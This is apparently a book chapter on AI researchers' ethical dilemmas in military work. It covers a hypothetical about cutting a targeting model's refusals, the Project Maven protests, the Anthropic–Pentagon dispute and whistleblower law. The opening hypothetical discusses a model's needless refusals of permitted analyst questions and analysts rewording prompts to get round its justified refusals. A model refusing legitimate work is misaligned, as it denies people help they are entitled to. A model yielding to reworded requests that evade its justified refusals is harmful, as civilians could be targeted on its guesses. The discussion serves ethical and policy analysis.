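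Suppose a military command asks an AI company's engineer, who has a security clearance, to make the company's model refuse less often. The command's analysts use the model to help choose targets, and it declined 300 of their 1,000 most recent questions. The engineer reads the 300 and finds that 270 of the refusals were needless. The analysts had asked for the range of a rocket, for instance, or whether a building was on a list of hospitals. The other 30 refusals were justified, because the analysts had asked which men in a village were militants and had supplied only ages and phone contacts.

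If the command wants fewer needless refusals, the engineer should help. She can retrain the model on questions like the 270 and then check that it still declines the 30. The refusal rate would fall from 30% to 3%. She knows what the work is for and is close to its use, but in this case she isn't contributing to any wrong. Leaving the model alone could do harm, since an analyst who can't find out that a building is a hospital may recommend bombing it.

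**The command sets a refusal limit of 1%.** The model may refuse only 10 questions in 1,000, so it must answer at least 20 that it would be right to refuse. The engineer should decline this limit and offer the 3% version. The laws of war require attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, and a model that guesses who is a militant helps them skip that check. It also misleads the soldiers, who may mistake the guess for intelligence.

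The questions are too highly classified for the researcher to see, so she gets only the score. She knows she can't tell whether a refused question asked for a rocket's range or a list of villagers. She should ask for someone with the right clearance to sort the refusals and give her a description that is safe to share. If the command won't allow this, she should not go ahead, because she would then be choosing not to know.

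**She worked on the general model.** A year earlier, she made it less likely to refuse harmless questions from the public, and the command later benefited from that change without her knowledge. She bears little or no blame for what the command's analysts do, because nobody could trace every customer's use of every improvement.

Suppose the country is under invasion, analysts have minutes to find the launchers firing on a city, and people die when the model refuses needlessly. The presumption in favour of helping is now very strong, and the researcher should deliver the 3% version with less testing than she would like and warn the command in writing. The decision is harder if the hurried retraining also makes the model answer 15 of the 30 questions it ought to refuse. She can probably accept that for a short time if analysts must confirm each name from separate evidence before anyone acts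 on it, but not if commanders will strike on the model's answer alone, even in an emergency.

If she declines, a colleague will do the work and skip the tests. This is a good reason for her to take on the 3% version herself, but it doesn't justify the 1% version, because she would be removing the same justified refusals as he would, even if she did it more carefully. Declining might also delay the command by several weeks, during which someone could reconsider.

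Suppose analysts later get round the remaining refusals by rewording their questions, a strike kills a family, and the command won't investigate. The engineer may have done nothing wrong the first time. But if she makes the next update without getting answers, she will do so knowing much more about what she is contributing to, as Lang did when he wrote his second note on Biko.

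## Can researchers, or their employers, refuse?

An engineer who turns down a targeting task can lose her job, and the military may still get the model from somebody else. Google employees have protested, petitioned and resigned since 2018 to try to stop military work. In 2026 Anthropic refused as a company, and the dispute led to two lawsuits and two conflicting rulings.

### Google's staff and Project Maven

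The Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to use commercial AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google became its main industry partner. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the work, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms and for weapons meant mainly to injure people or to help others do so. In October the company withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion military cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and partly because it lacked some of the security certifications the contract required.

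The protest got Google's own researchers out of Maven, but the military lost little because other companies carried on the work. Toh and Mullins (2026) report in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Palantir quickly took over Google's contract, and that Microsoft, Amazon and the image-recognition company Clarifai joined the project. Maven grew into the targeting platform that American forces have since used in Iraq, Syria and Iran.

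Google's ban on weapons and surveillance work lasted until 4 February 2025, when the company published new principles without it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. Google would now go ahead with projects where it judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the harms.

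Alex Turner, then a research scientist at the laboratory, later objected that this is not a principle. In his view, a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later, which is close to Davis's Ulysses contract. Google made such a commitment in 2018, but nobody outside the company could stop it from backing out.

### The 2026 petition and letter

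Turner has published the most detailed account of how Google came to sign a classified contract with the Pentagon. He isn't a neutral witness, because he campaigned against the contract and left because of it, and he is the only source for much of what he reports about private conversations.

His campaign began in January 2026, after federal officers shot dead two people during immigration operations and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He doubted that the company would care if 100 ordinary engineers resigned, because AI teams depend on a few people who are hard to replace. So he focused on one of them, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. Dean, Hassabis and the laboratory itself had all signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

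By late February the Department of Defense was pressing AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models. Turner wrote a petition asking Dean to stop Google from agreeing, and about 250 employees signed it within a day or two. In March Dean and other staff of Google and OpenAI signed a court brief in support of Anthropic. The New York Times then reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. They remembered its withdrawal from Maven, and the brief added to their fear that Google might pull out again. The report relied on anonymous sources, but it is the best evidence that the staff's actions, including the Maven protest eight years earlier, affected the customer.

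Turner also drafted contract terms and a plan for an internal review body. He took the plan to Dean and then to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner says the policy staff never gave him an assessment. He says other senior managers told him not to worry, because the leadership would never accept such a deal. In late April more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse all classified AI work.

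News of the contract broke on 27 April. It reportedly lets the department use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. The two sides agreed that nobody should use the models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, and that Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

Turner considers the promise about surveillance and weapons non-binding because it states only what "should not" happen. Suppose Google somehow learned that an agency was using Gemini to profile a peaceful protest movement, and the agency's lawyers considered this legal. Google could complain that the two sides had not intended this, but it could not stop the profiling and would probably struggle to prove a breach of contract.

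Google responded to criticism of the deal by saying that it still opposed the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It said that providing access to its commercial models on standard industry terms was a responsible way to support national security. According to Turner, Hassabis told staff that the company's principles hadn't changed and that it needed to work with democratic governments.

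Managers also pointed out that the department would get only "API access", which for an ordinary customer means sending requests that Google can screen. Turner guesses that the military's version probably runs on servers inside a sealed government network, where Google can't read anything. A company can't easily screen secret requests that never reach its own computers.

At about the same time, Google dropped out of the bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Turner accepts this as a sign that the company's internal checks sometimes work. That contract was easier to review because the drones' purpose was obvious, whereas reviewers can't tell from a general contract what each new use will be.

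The letters and the petition didn't win any binding limit. Turner thinks a threat by Dean to resign would have produced better terms, so he infers that Dean never made one. But Google might have signed anyway, and Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the terms he proposed. If so, the most Dean could have achieved was to stop Google from signing.

### Two resignations

Turner left after Google signed. He says he could no longer make himself work, turned down an approach from OpenAI, and was unemployed when he published his account. He knew of only one other person who had left over the contract, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. Dean had also left by early August, but nothing public links his departure to the contract.

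Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned in October. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently through power grids. She began to have doubts when she learned about Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies cloud and AI services to Israel's military. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon contract became public, and took sick leave and holiday. In a letter to colleagues, she urged them to "stay human" and argued that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions would be "a net evil".

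The two engineers objected to different things. Turner wanted Google to supply the military on better terms, and his draft would have allowed missile defence. Liguori had stopped believing that the technology would do more good than harm. Her work had nothing to do with weapons, so on most views of complicity she would bear little blame for a strike. But she didn't need to know about any particular strike to decide she no longer wanted to help the company. People can therefore resign on these grounds even when their employer hides how its technology is used.

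The two resignations don't seem to have changed the contract, but they made public some of what had happened inside Google, including the reassurances managers gave before the company signed.

### Anthropic's two limits

A company can refuse on behalf of all its staff, and it has lawyers to support it. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all the department's contracts for AI services. The order was in a memo, under a heading that called for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". Existing suppliers had 180 days to accept the new term.

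Anthropic was already in talks about this. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed. American intelligence and defence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026 the usage policy for these agencies was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human intervention. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, and the company dropped most of them but kept these two.

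Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the department's technology chief. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency that buys location records from a data broker has never had enough staff to track millions of people with them, but a model could do it.

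Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said that the department had many other vendors and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei replied publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

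Before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to the armed forces. Both men allowed the department up to six months to phase Claude out. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

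### Two courts, two answers

The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. The law at issue in the California case lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly, to cover manipulation by any person. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges under it.

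Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, that they had given it no chance to respond first, and that it did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had kept the same two limits for about two years, during which the department vetted it for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work. Nobody had mentioned such a risk until the argument became public. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

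The government's lawyers answered that the government would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had kept its refusal private. Lin did not accept this, partly because the private talks had stayed respectful and continued even after the designation. But her ruling doesn't require the department to buy from Anthropic, and she repeated that it may choose its own suppliers.

The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the second designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that testing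 the current model settles little when the military will need a very different one in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

On 25 September the court ruled for the government by two votes to one. The ruling depended largely on whether a supplier must intend harm to count as a risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, summarises the reasoning. Katsas and Rao, in the majority, read "manipulate" as skilful control and "deny" as declining to allow something, neither of which requires a bad motive. For them, the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Henderson argued in her dissent that Congress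 had meant deceptive sabotage by "nefarious actors", and that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce contract terms that the department finds too restrictive.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees with the company on the definition, arguing that the judges relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words point to other threats. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-government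 rulings in three major cases since 2018.

For now the September ruling stands, and Anthropic remains shut out of the department's supply chain.

### Should suppliers set limits on a democracy's army?

The government has an argument that would matter even if officials had treated Anthropic impeccably. Toh and Mullins quote Michael as saying that the rules and policies of the American military can't be "in the hands of one private company". MeriTalk reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

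1. Voters elect a president and a Congress, which decide through laws and orders what the armed forces may do.
2. If those laws allow a use of AI, the people's representatives have left it open to the military.
3. A supplier that forbids the use puts its own judgement in place of theirs, and voters can't remove the supplier's executives.
4. Only a few companies make the best models, and the military builds its systems around them. A supplier's rule can therefore bind the armed forces almost as a law would.
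5. The department should therefore buy models only from companies that accept any lawful use.

The argument is strongest where a supplier could interfere in the middle of an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Calling the company is not a sensible safeguard when drones are approaching a base and a commander has three minutes to respond. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a similar point for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the president. He thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of something the military depends on.

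The government also pointed to an episode in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, presumably because questions about dangerous germs look the same whoever asks them. Anthropic helped to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. Still, the episode shows that limits written for the general public can get in the way of public health staff.

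Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not change a model, shut it down or read what officials typed into it once it was deployed. The company's two limits were promises in a contract, so breaking them would have led to a legal dispute rather than a model shutting down in battle. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

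The second step of the argument is also weaker than it looks, because a use can be lawful simply because Congress never considered it. That is true of much of what AI could do with commercially available data about Americans. Hegseth's memo didn't come from Congress either. If Congress voted to permit a particular kind of surveillance after a public debate, a company that still refused would find it harder to claim that it was protecting democracy.

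A department spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Taken at face value, the two sides ruled out much the same things, but they disagreed about who would interpret the words. The department could decide later that a certain kind of data analysis isn't surveillance, or that a person who switches on a drone swarm counts as human involvement. Under "any lawful use", the supplier would then have no grounds to object.

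Seventeen former officials made a related point in a brief supporting the rehearing. They argued that the department had never explained why it should be able to conduct mass domestic surveillance, "much less how it could exercise it lawfully", according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026). The group called itself bipartisan, though two prominent signatories, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, had been national security advisers to Democratic presidents.

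Turning down a sale also doesn't give a company a veto. If a shipyard won't build submarines, the navy can go to another yard. Hegseth said he had plenty of other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to one. Even Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. So the argument for democratic control supports finding another supplier, but gives little support for telling contractors to stop dealing with the first one.

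The fourth step, about dependence, is harder to dismiss. Claude was the first of the leading models on the military's classified networks, and by setting a six-month phase-out the department admitted that it couldn't drop it overnight. Toh and Mullins share Michael's worry about private power over the conduct of war, but their remedy is for the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee the systems it relies on, especially the data behind them. Signing with more companies leaves the military dependent on the industry as a whole, even if no single firm can dictate terms. Rebuilding that ability would be slow and expensive, and the researchers who did the work would be civil servants or soldiers, who have less room to refuse than Google's staff had.

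On balance, the government has a good case against any supplier that wants to approve operations as they happen. Its case is much weaker when a company states its limits before the sale and the military can reject them by buying from another supplier.

### What gives a refusal force

Turner was probably right that scarcity matters more than numbers. He also preferred one indispensable scientist to a group, because an employer can split a group. If five senior people threaten to resign together, and the threat works only if all five hold firm, even an 80% chance that each will independently resist a large retention bonus leaves only about a 33% chance that all of them will, compared with 80% for one person acting alone. The weakness of his plan was that it depended entirely on what one man was willing to do.

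A company that is hard to replace also has leverage, but the government has more reason to compel it. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act made sense only if Claude was valuable enough to seize. The government has no comparable power to make a civilian researcher keep working.

What people can refuse depends on what they know about how their work will be used. Google's staff could protest against Project Maven in 2018 because it was a separate project with a known purpose. Under a contract that allows any lawful use, an agency can use the same model to fill in travel forms and to rank targets, and it doesn't tell the company which it is doing. An engineer who objects only to the targeting has no separate project to decline, so she must either accept every use or leave.

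Asking questions can also hurt a supplier. One reason Michael gave for calling Anthropic a risk was that its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during an operation. He was referring to a remark by an unnamed executive to a software supplier. Michael didn't identify anything the company had done to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the department that he had no objection to that use. A supplier that reads this memo might conclude that it is safer to do as Lang did with Biko's bruise and not ask.

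A senior AI researcher has less to lose by leaving than almost anyone else with a dual loyalty. A competitor had approached Turner, whereas the Navy nurse at Guantánamo risked a court-martial and the loss of his clearance. A junior engineer with a family has more to lose than a senior researcher, as does a foreigner whose right to stay in the country depends on the job.

The cost to Anthropic was very large. It feared losing at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars overall in 2026. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the US Food and Drug Administration. After the September ruling, lawyers advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic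 Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic made some of these forecasts while asking a court for help, so they may be too high.

Competitors seem to have mattered most. In 2018 many Google employees objected to Maven, knew what they were objecting to and got what they wanted from Google, but the project continued without the company. Few companies could do what Anthropic did, yet OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. Turner believes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could have held out together if Google had shown some independence earlier, although he expects that xAI would have supplied the military anyway. Rival companies that agree not to sell to a customer may also break competition law.

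A professional association could in theory organise individuals across companies, as the Israeli Medical Association did for doctors who would not force-feed prisoners. Turner tried this too, at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in February 2026. Almost everyone in the room raised a hand in favour of a statement defending Anthropic's right to do business, and the organisers promised to poll the members. By his account, the poll never took place and no statement followed. He says the association's interim director gave him several reasons, including that Anthropic had already made its position clear. Even a firm statement would have been harder to enforce than the psychologists' 2015 ban, because no AI researcher could have lost a licence for ignoring it.

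### Does a company's refusal protect its researchers?

Anthropic refused on its researchers' behalf, which no employer did for Lang, Burney or the Navy nurse. No researcher had to tell a commander alone that Claude should not run an autonomous weapon. If only one engineer had refused, the department could have asked the company to take her off the project. Instead, it faced a company that could afford to fight in two courts.

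But the protection covered only the two excluded uses. Anthropic's staff still worked on a model that the military reportedly used to find targets in Iran, and the company did not object in principle to such work. The limits also depended on the customer's honesty, and may therefore have done more to reassure researchers than to protect people under surveillance. The government's version of Claude recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not see the scores, so its researchers would not have known if someone had broken the rules.

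According to Michael, the refusal also moved most of the classified work to other companies' models. In October, Toh and Mullins were less sure that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, though the reports they cite of difficulties in removing Claude date from March. Engineers at OpenAI, Google and the other suppliers, whose contracts give them weaker grounds for objecting, now face the dilemma that Anthropic's engineers escaped.

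For the people affected, the move to a new supplier matters only if that supplier's limits or skills differ. OpenAI's agreement excludes similar uses, with qualifications, and OpenAI tightened its wording on surveillance after public criticism. Anthropic's refusal probably helped there, because it had focused public attention on those two uses. It also gave courts, journalists and legislators several months to examine the question, which is of some use even if the department got what it wanted in the end.

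The effect on researchers elsewhere depends heavily on the courts. Thirty-eight people who work on AI at major companies told Lin that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. If her view prevails, an employer that backs its staff can lose a contract but should not be punished further. If the appeals ruling stands, the government may also cut that employer off from other contractors.

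If declining to allow a use can count as a supply-chain risk whatever the motive, a refusal that engineers have trained into a model might qualify as easily as a contract clause. The judges did not decide this question, but a cautious company lawyer could still raise it the next time an engineer wants to leave a justified refusal in place.

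## Can a researcher report misuse when the work is secret?

An engineer who can't stop a harmful use of a model may still want to tell someone who can. If the work is classified, she may commit a crime by telling someone who isn't authorised to hear it, and the person who is authorised may belong to the agency she is complaining about. Doctors in immigration detention have faced milder versions of this problem. Two cases ended fairly well for the doctors, though not always for the detainees.

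### Australia's Border Force Act

Section 42 of Australia's Border Force Act, in force from 1 July 2015, made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, for an "entrusted person" to record or disclose almost anything learned on the job. Petrie (2017) explains in *Bills Digest No. 34, 2017–18*, a briefing for the Australian parliament, that the term covered the immigration department's own staff and could also cover its contractors. Doctors and nurses in the detention centres were therefore at risk of prosecution.

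One exception in the Act let staff disclose information if they reasonably believed this was necessary to prevent or lessen a serious threat to someone's life or health. A doctor could presumably report that a patient had sepsis. The exception was less useful to a doctor who wanted to tell a newspaper that months in a camp were making children ill, because a court might not agree that the disclosure was necessary. In an open letter, forty people who had worked in the centres pointed out that they had to report child abuse they saw in Australia, but could go to prison for speaking up about child abuse in the centres. The United Nations expert on migrants' rights postponed a visit in September 2015 because he thought the Act would discourage staff from talking to him.

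In July 2016 Doctors for Refugees challenged the secrecy rules in the High Court, arguing that they breached the constitution's implied freedom of political communication. That September the department exempted health practitioners without publicising the change. Associated Press (2016) reported that the doctors' lawyers found the exemption in court papers in October and learned that the government had made it shortly before filing its defence. The lawsuit was probably not the only reason for the exemption, since medical associations had been protesting for a year.

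Teachers and social workers in the same centres still faced prison, so the doctors continued the case. The government then narrowed the offence for everyone to disclosures that could cause particular kinds of harm, and backdated the change to 2015. FLS's *doctors for refugees*, published by the legal service that ran the case, calls these reforms substantial. The Law Council of Australia expected the effect to be "very modest in practice", according to Petrie, partly because the bill treated disclosing any document with a security classification as harmful.

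The government may never have prosecuted anyone under section 42, but a campaigner interviewed in RNZ's *secrecy exemption should extend to nauru teachers* thought the threat of jail had still intimidated staff. Doctors were exempted first because they had strong professional associations and because health practitioners are an easy group to exempt. To exempt AI researchers, a government would first have to decide who counts as one.

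### Scott Allen and Pamela McPherson

Scott Allen, an internist, and Pamela McPherson, a psychiatrist, inspected family detention centres for the civil rights office of the US Department of Homeland Security. They were outside experts on contract and treated nobody there. In 2014 they found a centre in Artesia, New Mexico, so bad that they recommended closing it while they were still visiting. The department closed it, Allen recalled in ACP Internist's *From internist to whistleblower on detention facilities* (2019).

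In 2018 the Trump administration expanded family detention, and the two doctors feared that many more children would face problems the department had never fixed. In ten inspections they had found severe weight loss in children, dangerously slow medical attention, and children given adult doses of vaccines, according to Government Accountability Project's *Dr. Scott Allen and Dr. Pam McPherson*. Their lawyer, Dana Gold, described in testimony to Congress what they did next (Gold (2019), in *Written Statement for the Record*).

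1. In June 2018 they reported their concerns to the civil rights office's managers, the department's inspector general and Congress. An inspector general is an agency's internal watchdog, with some independence from the managers it investigates.
2. The civil rights office refused to investigate, on the grounds that the complaint now belonged to the inspector general. The inspector general never acknowledged receiving it.
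3. In July they wrote to the leaders of the Senate's whistleblower caucus.
4. From November they spoke to the press. In December, after a seven-year-old girl died in the custody of the border authorities, they wrote in the Washington Post that they had warned the department a child could die.

Both doctors were still working for the civil rights office in September 2019, and Gold reported no retaliation. The Government Accountability Project, which represented them, credits the legal advice they took before escalating their complaint. It has an interest in saying so, but the advice did keep them within the law at each step. Fourteen medical organisations, including the American Medical Association, also wrote to Congress in support a week after the doctors presented their findings to two senators. Nothing the doctors wanted to disclose was classified, so they could go to the press when the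 official channels failed. An AI researcher on a classified network could do everything they did except go to the press.

Their reports helped lawyers get infants out of detention, and the Biden administration largely ended family detention in late 2021. The second Trump administration brought it back in 2025 and cut most of the civil rights office's staff.

Ellen Gallagher, a policy adviser in the same office, had a harder time getting anyone to listen. From 2014 she reported that immigration authorities were putting mentally ill detainees in solitary confinement. She tried her managers, the inspector general, the federal agency that handles whistleblower disclosures, and Congress. Nobody had retaliated against her by the time Gold testified, but none of these bodies had investigated the whole problem, and in May 2019 she went to the press. A ban on retaliation makes reporting safer, but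 it doesn't oblige anyone to act on the report.

### Four people who see the same misuse

Suppose the analysts who wanted a model to pick out militants in a village get to use one on a classified network. A strike based on one of the model's guesses kills a family, and the commander won't investigate. If an AI researcher finds out, her options in the United States depend on who employs her.

#### An intelligence agency's employee

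The main law, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* in the U.S. Code, protects staff of the CIA, the NSA, four other named agencies and any others the president designates. It doesn't cover the FBI, which has separate rules. A researcher at a covered agency can report misuse to her agency's head or inspector general, the inspector general for all the intelligence agencies, or the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees them all. She can also tell a congressional intelligence committee or one of its members.

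Under the statute published by GovInfo, she must reasonably believe that her information shows a violation of law, mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The family's death might qualify as a violation of law if the analysts skipped a check that the laws of war require. It might also qualify as a danger, but it isn't clear that "public" includes villagers in another country.

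A second law sets out how a complaint about classified work formally reaches Congress:

1. She gives the complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible and an "urgent concern". That means a serious problem, abuse or violation in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about policy.
2. If it is, the inspector general sends it to the agency's head, who has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees.
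3. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes it on inaccurately, she may contact the committees herself. She must first tell the agency's head that she intends to, and follow instructions on how to do it securely.

The second step failed in 2019, when a CIA officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but government lawyers advised the acting Director of National Intelligence that it wasn't an urgent concern, and he withheld it from Congress for weeks. Congress has since given the inspector general alone the power to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern.

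#### A soldier

A soldier has the simplest route to Congress. Under the military whistleblower law, nobody may stop her from communicating with a member of Congress or an inspector general, unless the communication is unlawful. She can also report up her chain of command. The law protects reports of lawbreaking, abuse of authority and danger. A soldier posted to an intelligence agency keeps this protection.

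The protection doesn't cover unlawful communications, and she breaks the law if she puts classified details of the strike in an ordinary email to her senator. She should instead write that she has a classified concern and ask for a cleared person and a secure room. If her commander punishes her for contacting the senator, an inspector general investigates and a military board can correct her record, but she can't sue the commander for damages.

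#### A defence contractor's employee

An engineer at a Department of Defense contractor, such as an AI company, has stronger remedies if the contract is an ordinary military one. She may report an abuse of authority connected with the contract, or a substantial and specific danger, to Congress, an inspector general, the officials who manage the contract, or a manager at her company responsible for investigating misconduct. If the company retaliates, she can complain to the department's inspector general and can later sue the company and have a jury hear the case.

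However, this law excludes contractors' work for intelligence agencies. Staff doing that work had a serious gap in their protection until January 2018, when Congress extended the intelligence employees' law to them. They may now report to much the same people as agency staff, and to supervisors at the contractor, according to the text published by FindLaw. But the law leaves enforcement mainly to the executive branch, so unlike other defence contractors' staff, they cannot take their case to court.

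The dividing line could be hard for an AI engineer to find. Maven has served both combatant commands and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which is on the intelligence list. An engineer who supports both might need a lawyer to work out which law protects her report, and the lawyer would need a clearance to hear the details.

#### An uncleared employee of the AI company

An AI developer's uncleared staff usually hear about misuse second-hand, if at all. Suppose a cleared colleague returns upset from a military command and tells an uncleared engineer about a strike that involved misuse. The colleague has probably committed an offence. The engineer may commit one too if she repeats what she heard, because the Espionage Act, the main US law against leaking defence information, also applies to people who never held a clearance.

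She can safely ask a cleared lawyer or manager at the company to look into it, or give an inspector general or a committee the programme's name, if it is public, and suggest they ask about it. As an employee of a defence contractor she may have the same protection as her cleared colleague, but she has much less evidence to show an investigator. Her complaint will be stronger if it is based on what she knows first-hand, for example that the company advertised safeguards it had switched off.

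### Losing a clearance

The Navy nurse at Guantánamo kept his job but nearly lost the security clearance it required. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Making Lawful Disclosures*, the law has banned officials since 2014 from using clearance decisions to punish someone for a lawful disclosure, and an inspector general who reviews a complaint of such reprisal must carry out fact-finding.

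The ban is difficult to enforce. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) explains that it doesn't cover a legitimate decision that the agency can justify independently of the whistleblower's report. Clearance checks cover so much of a person's private life that an agency looking for a justification can often find one. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the executive branch decides who can be trusted with secrets, and judges have rarely second-guessed such decisions since.

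Retaliation against a contractor's employee can be invisible. If the agency suspends her clearance and her firm has no unclassified work for her, the firm can let her go and truthfully say that it had nothing against her.

### California's law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state law written to protect staff who report dangers at leading AI developers. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway.

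The law would do little for someone reporting the strike on the village. The full text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets several conditions:

- The employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who adapts models for a military customer might not be. Late amendments narrowed this group, as Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported.
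- The danger must be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- The model must help to create a weapon of mass destruction, commit what would be a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. An analyst who approves each target probably counts as oversight.
- Risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" do not count. The California State Assembly lists this among the exemptions that legislators added as the bill went through.

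The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so a secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract might override it. The engineer could still report under the Act's other ground that her company had broken its published safety rules or lied about a catastrophic risk. California's older whistleblower law still protects every employee, but only when they report a suspected violation of law.

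### The bill in Congress

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report any failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't exclude government activities. Someone fired for reporting could get her job back with double back pay, and an employer could not make her sign these rights away. LawAI, a legal research group, thinks the most important feature is that the employee doesn't have to identify a law that was broken.

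The bill has two limits for secret work. It covers employers engaged in commerce, so it seems to leave out soldiers and civil servants, who must rely on the older laws. It also protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure. She may tell any regulator or member of Congress, but the bill doesn't protect her if she describes the strike to one who lacks the right clearance, or does so outside a secure setting.

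It is still only a bill, and BillTrack50 lists its referral to a Senate committee in May 2025 as the last action. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, thought this was the proposal's best chance of a vote. POGO, a watchdog organisation, has since described the defence bill as "almost done", but Congress could still drop the amendment from the final text. Congress might also weaken California's law before passing a federal replacement. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years.

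### The European Union's channel

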